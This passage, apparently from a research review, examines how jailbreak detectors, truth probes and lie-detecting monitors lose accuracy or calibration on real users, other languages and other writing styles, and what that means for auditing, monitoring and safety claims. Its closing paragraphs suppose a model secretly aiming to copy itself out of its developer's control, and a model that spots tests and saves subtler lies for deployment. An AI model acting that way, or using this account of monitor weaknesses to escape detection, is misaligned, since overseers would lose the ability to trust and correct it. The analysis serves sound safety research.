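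### Real users, other languages and other writing styles

Jailbreak detectors flag prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules. Many of them, like lie detectors, read activations and need a threshold. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection. On harmless prompts from real users, a detector called MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. Four other detectors also mostly exceeded 5%.

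When the team reset MTK's thresholds using real users' prompts, its false positive rate went back to 3.2–5.4%, but its average detection rate fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of its apparent success had therefore depended on the extra false positives.

The results also include both poor ranking and badly placed thresholds. On Llama-3, a linear probe ranked one family of attacks barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.586, so no threshold would have helped much. MTK ranked the same family well, with an AUROC of 0.918, but caught only 0.2% of it at the threshold used. On Llama-2, MTK's detection of this family rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, so a judgment of the detector depends heavily on whether about two more false alarms per hundred prompts are acceptable.

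A probe's probabilities can become poorly calibrated on new data even when it ranks examples almost as well as before. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem. For Qwen3-4B, a probe trained on English problems had an average AUROC of 0.729 on nine other languages, close to the 0.758 of probes trained on each language. But its average ECE was 0.125, four times the 0.031 of the probes trained on each language.

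Recalibration with labels from all ten languages lowered the ECE only to 0.099. The model solved 71.6% of the problems in English and 14.5% in Swahili, so the same score can correspond to different probabilities in different languages, and a single correction can't account for this. A separate offset for each language might work better and would require only the success rate in each.

Paganelli and colleagues also used the predictions to choose which of several models should answer each problem, balancing accuracy against cost. Probes trained on all ten languages led to better choices than probes trained only on English. Recalibrating the English probes closed only 26% of the gap, because the multilingual probes also ranked problems better. This supports the view that discrimination matters more than calibration, though the labels that improved discrimination came from the target languages.

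Results on medical questions are more reassuring, because shifts in the best threshold reduced accuracy only modestly. Mishra and colleagues had a language model rewrite exam questions and answers in four styles, and tested truth probes trained on the textbook style. For Llama-3-8B, the best threshold was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for colloquial writing.

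| Style | AUROC | Accuracy at 0.5 | Accuracy at best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.808 | 74.0% | 76.5% |
| Patient | 0.730 | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Clinical note | 0.681 | 59.5% | 65.0% |
| Colloquial | 0.699 | 63.0% | 68.0% |

Many of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off a long way changed few verdicts. The researchers chose the best cut-offs using the test data, which exaggerates how much moving the cut-off helps. Most of the lost accuracy came from weaker ranking.

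Across four models and four styles, the probabilities had an average ECE of 0.341, which Platt scaling with labelled examples reduced to 0.135. On a different collection of medical exam questions, the probes' AUROC dropped by 0.21 on average, to 0.56. That is close to the 0.5 expected from chance, so a better threshold would help little.

### Auditing, monitoring and claims about belief

An auditor who can investigate 50 replies starts with the 50 highest scores. She needs a good ranking but no threshold, so the argument for ignoring calibration is strong here. AUROC is a reasonable summary, but the number of real problems among the top 50 is a better one. Cooney and colleagues call this use the weak hope for lie detectors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 could help her, even if it partly detects general misbehaviour rather than lying, because she will check the replies it ranks highly by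 other means. Calibration matters again if she pools replies from several models, since a score that is high for one model may be ordinary for another.

A monitor classifies each reply as it arrives, so it needs a threshold. The relevant measures are the share of lies caught at a tolerable false positive rate and the false positive rate on real traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are lies. A detector that catches 73% of them at a 1% false positive rate raises 73 correct alarms and 999 false ones. If the false positive rate on real traffic is 5%, false alarms rise to 4,995.

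How much that matters depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie and colleagues tested probes that flag high-stakes conversations. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of these conversations, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a monitor. They argue that a higher false positive rate is acceptable when an alarm only triggers further analysis.

A developer can test in advance whether a threshold will work on new data. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), which studies detectors of harmful requests, chooses a threshold on some matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and counts the errors that threshold produces on the others.

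Claims about what a model believes need the most. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming, in a safety argument, that there is less than a 5% probability that a model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. A ranking cannot supply that number. If the model denies the goal and the detector stays silent, the odds that it is lying become

odds after = odds before × (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR).

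Suppose the prior probability of a lie is 20% and each detector is equally accurate on lies and honest replies. If the judge, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, doesn't flag a reply, the probability that the reply is a lie falls to 5.2%. If the Did-You-Lie probe, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65, doesn't flag it, the probability falls only to 12%. Asking again helps less than it seems to, because a detector that misses a lie once may miss it every time.

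The TPR in this formula must also hold for lies that nobody has seen before, and it cannot be estimated from honest data. For this reason, Cooney and colleagues want teams to compete, with one side training models to lie undetected and the other trying to catch them. Even then, a capable model might recognise the test and tell easily detected lies there, while saving subtler ones for deployment.
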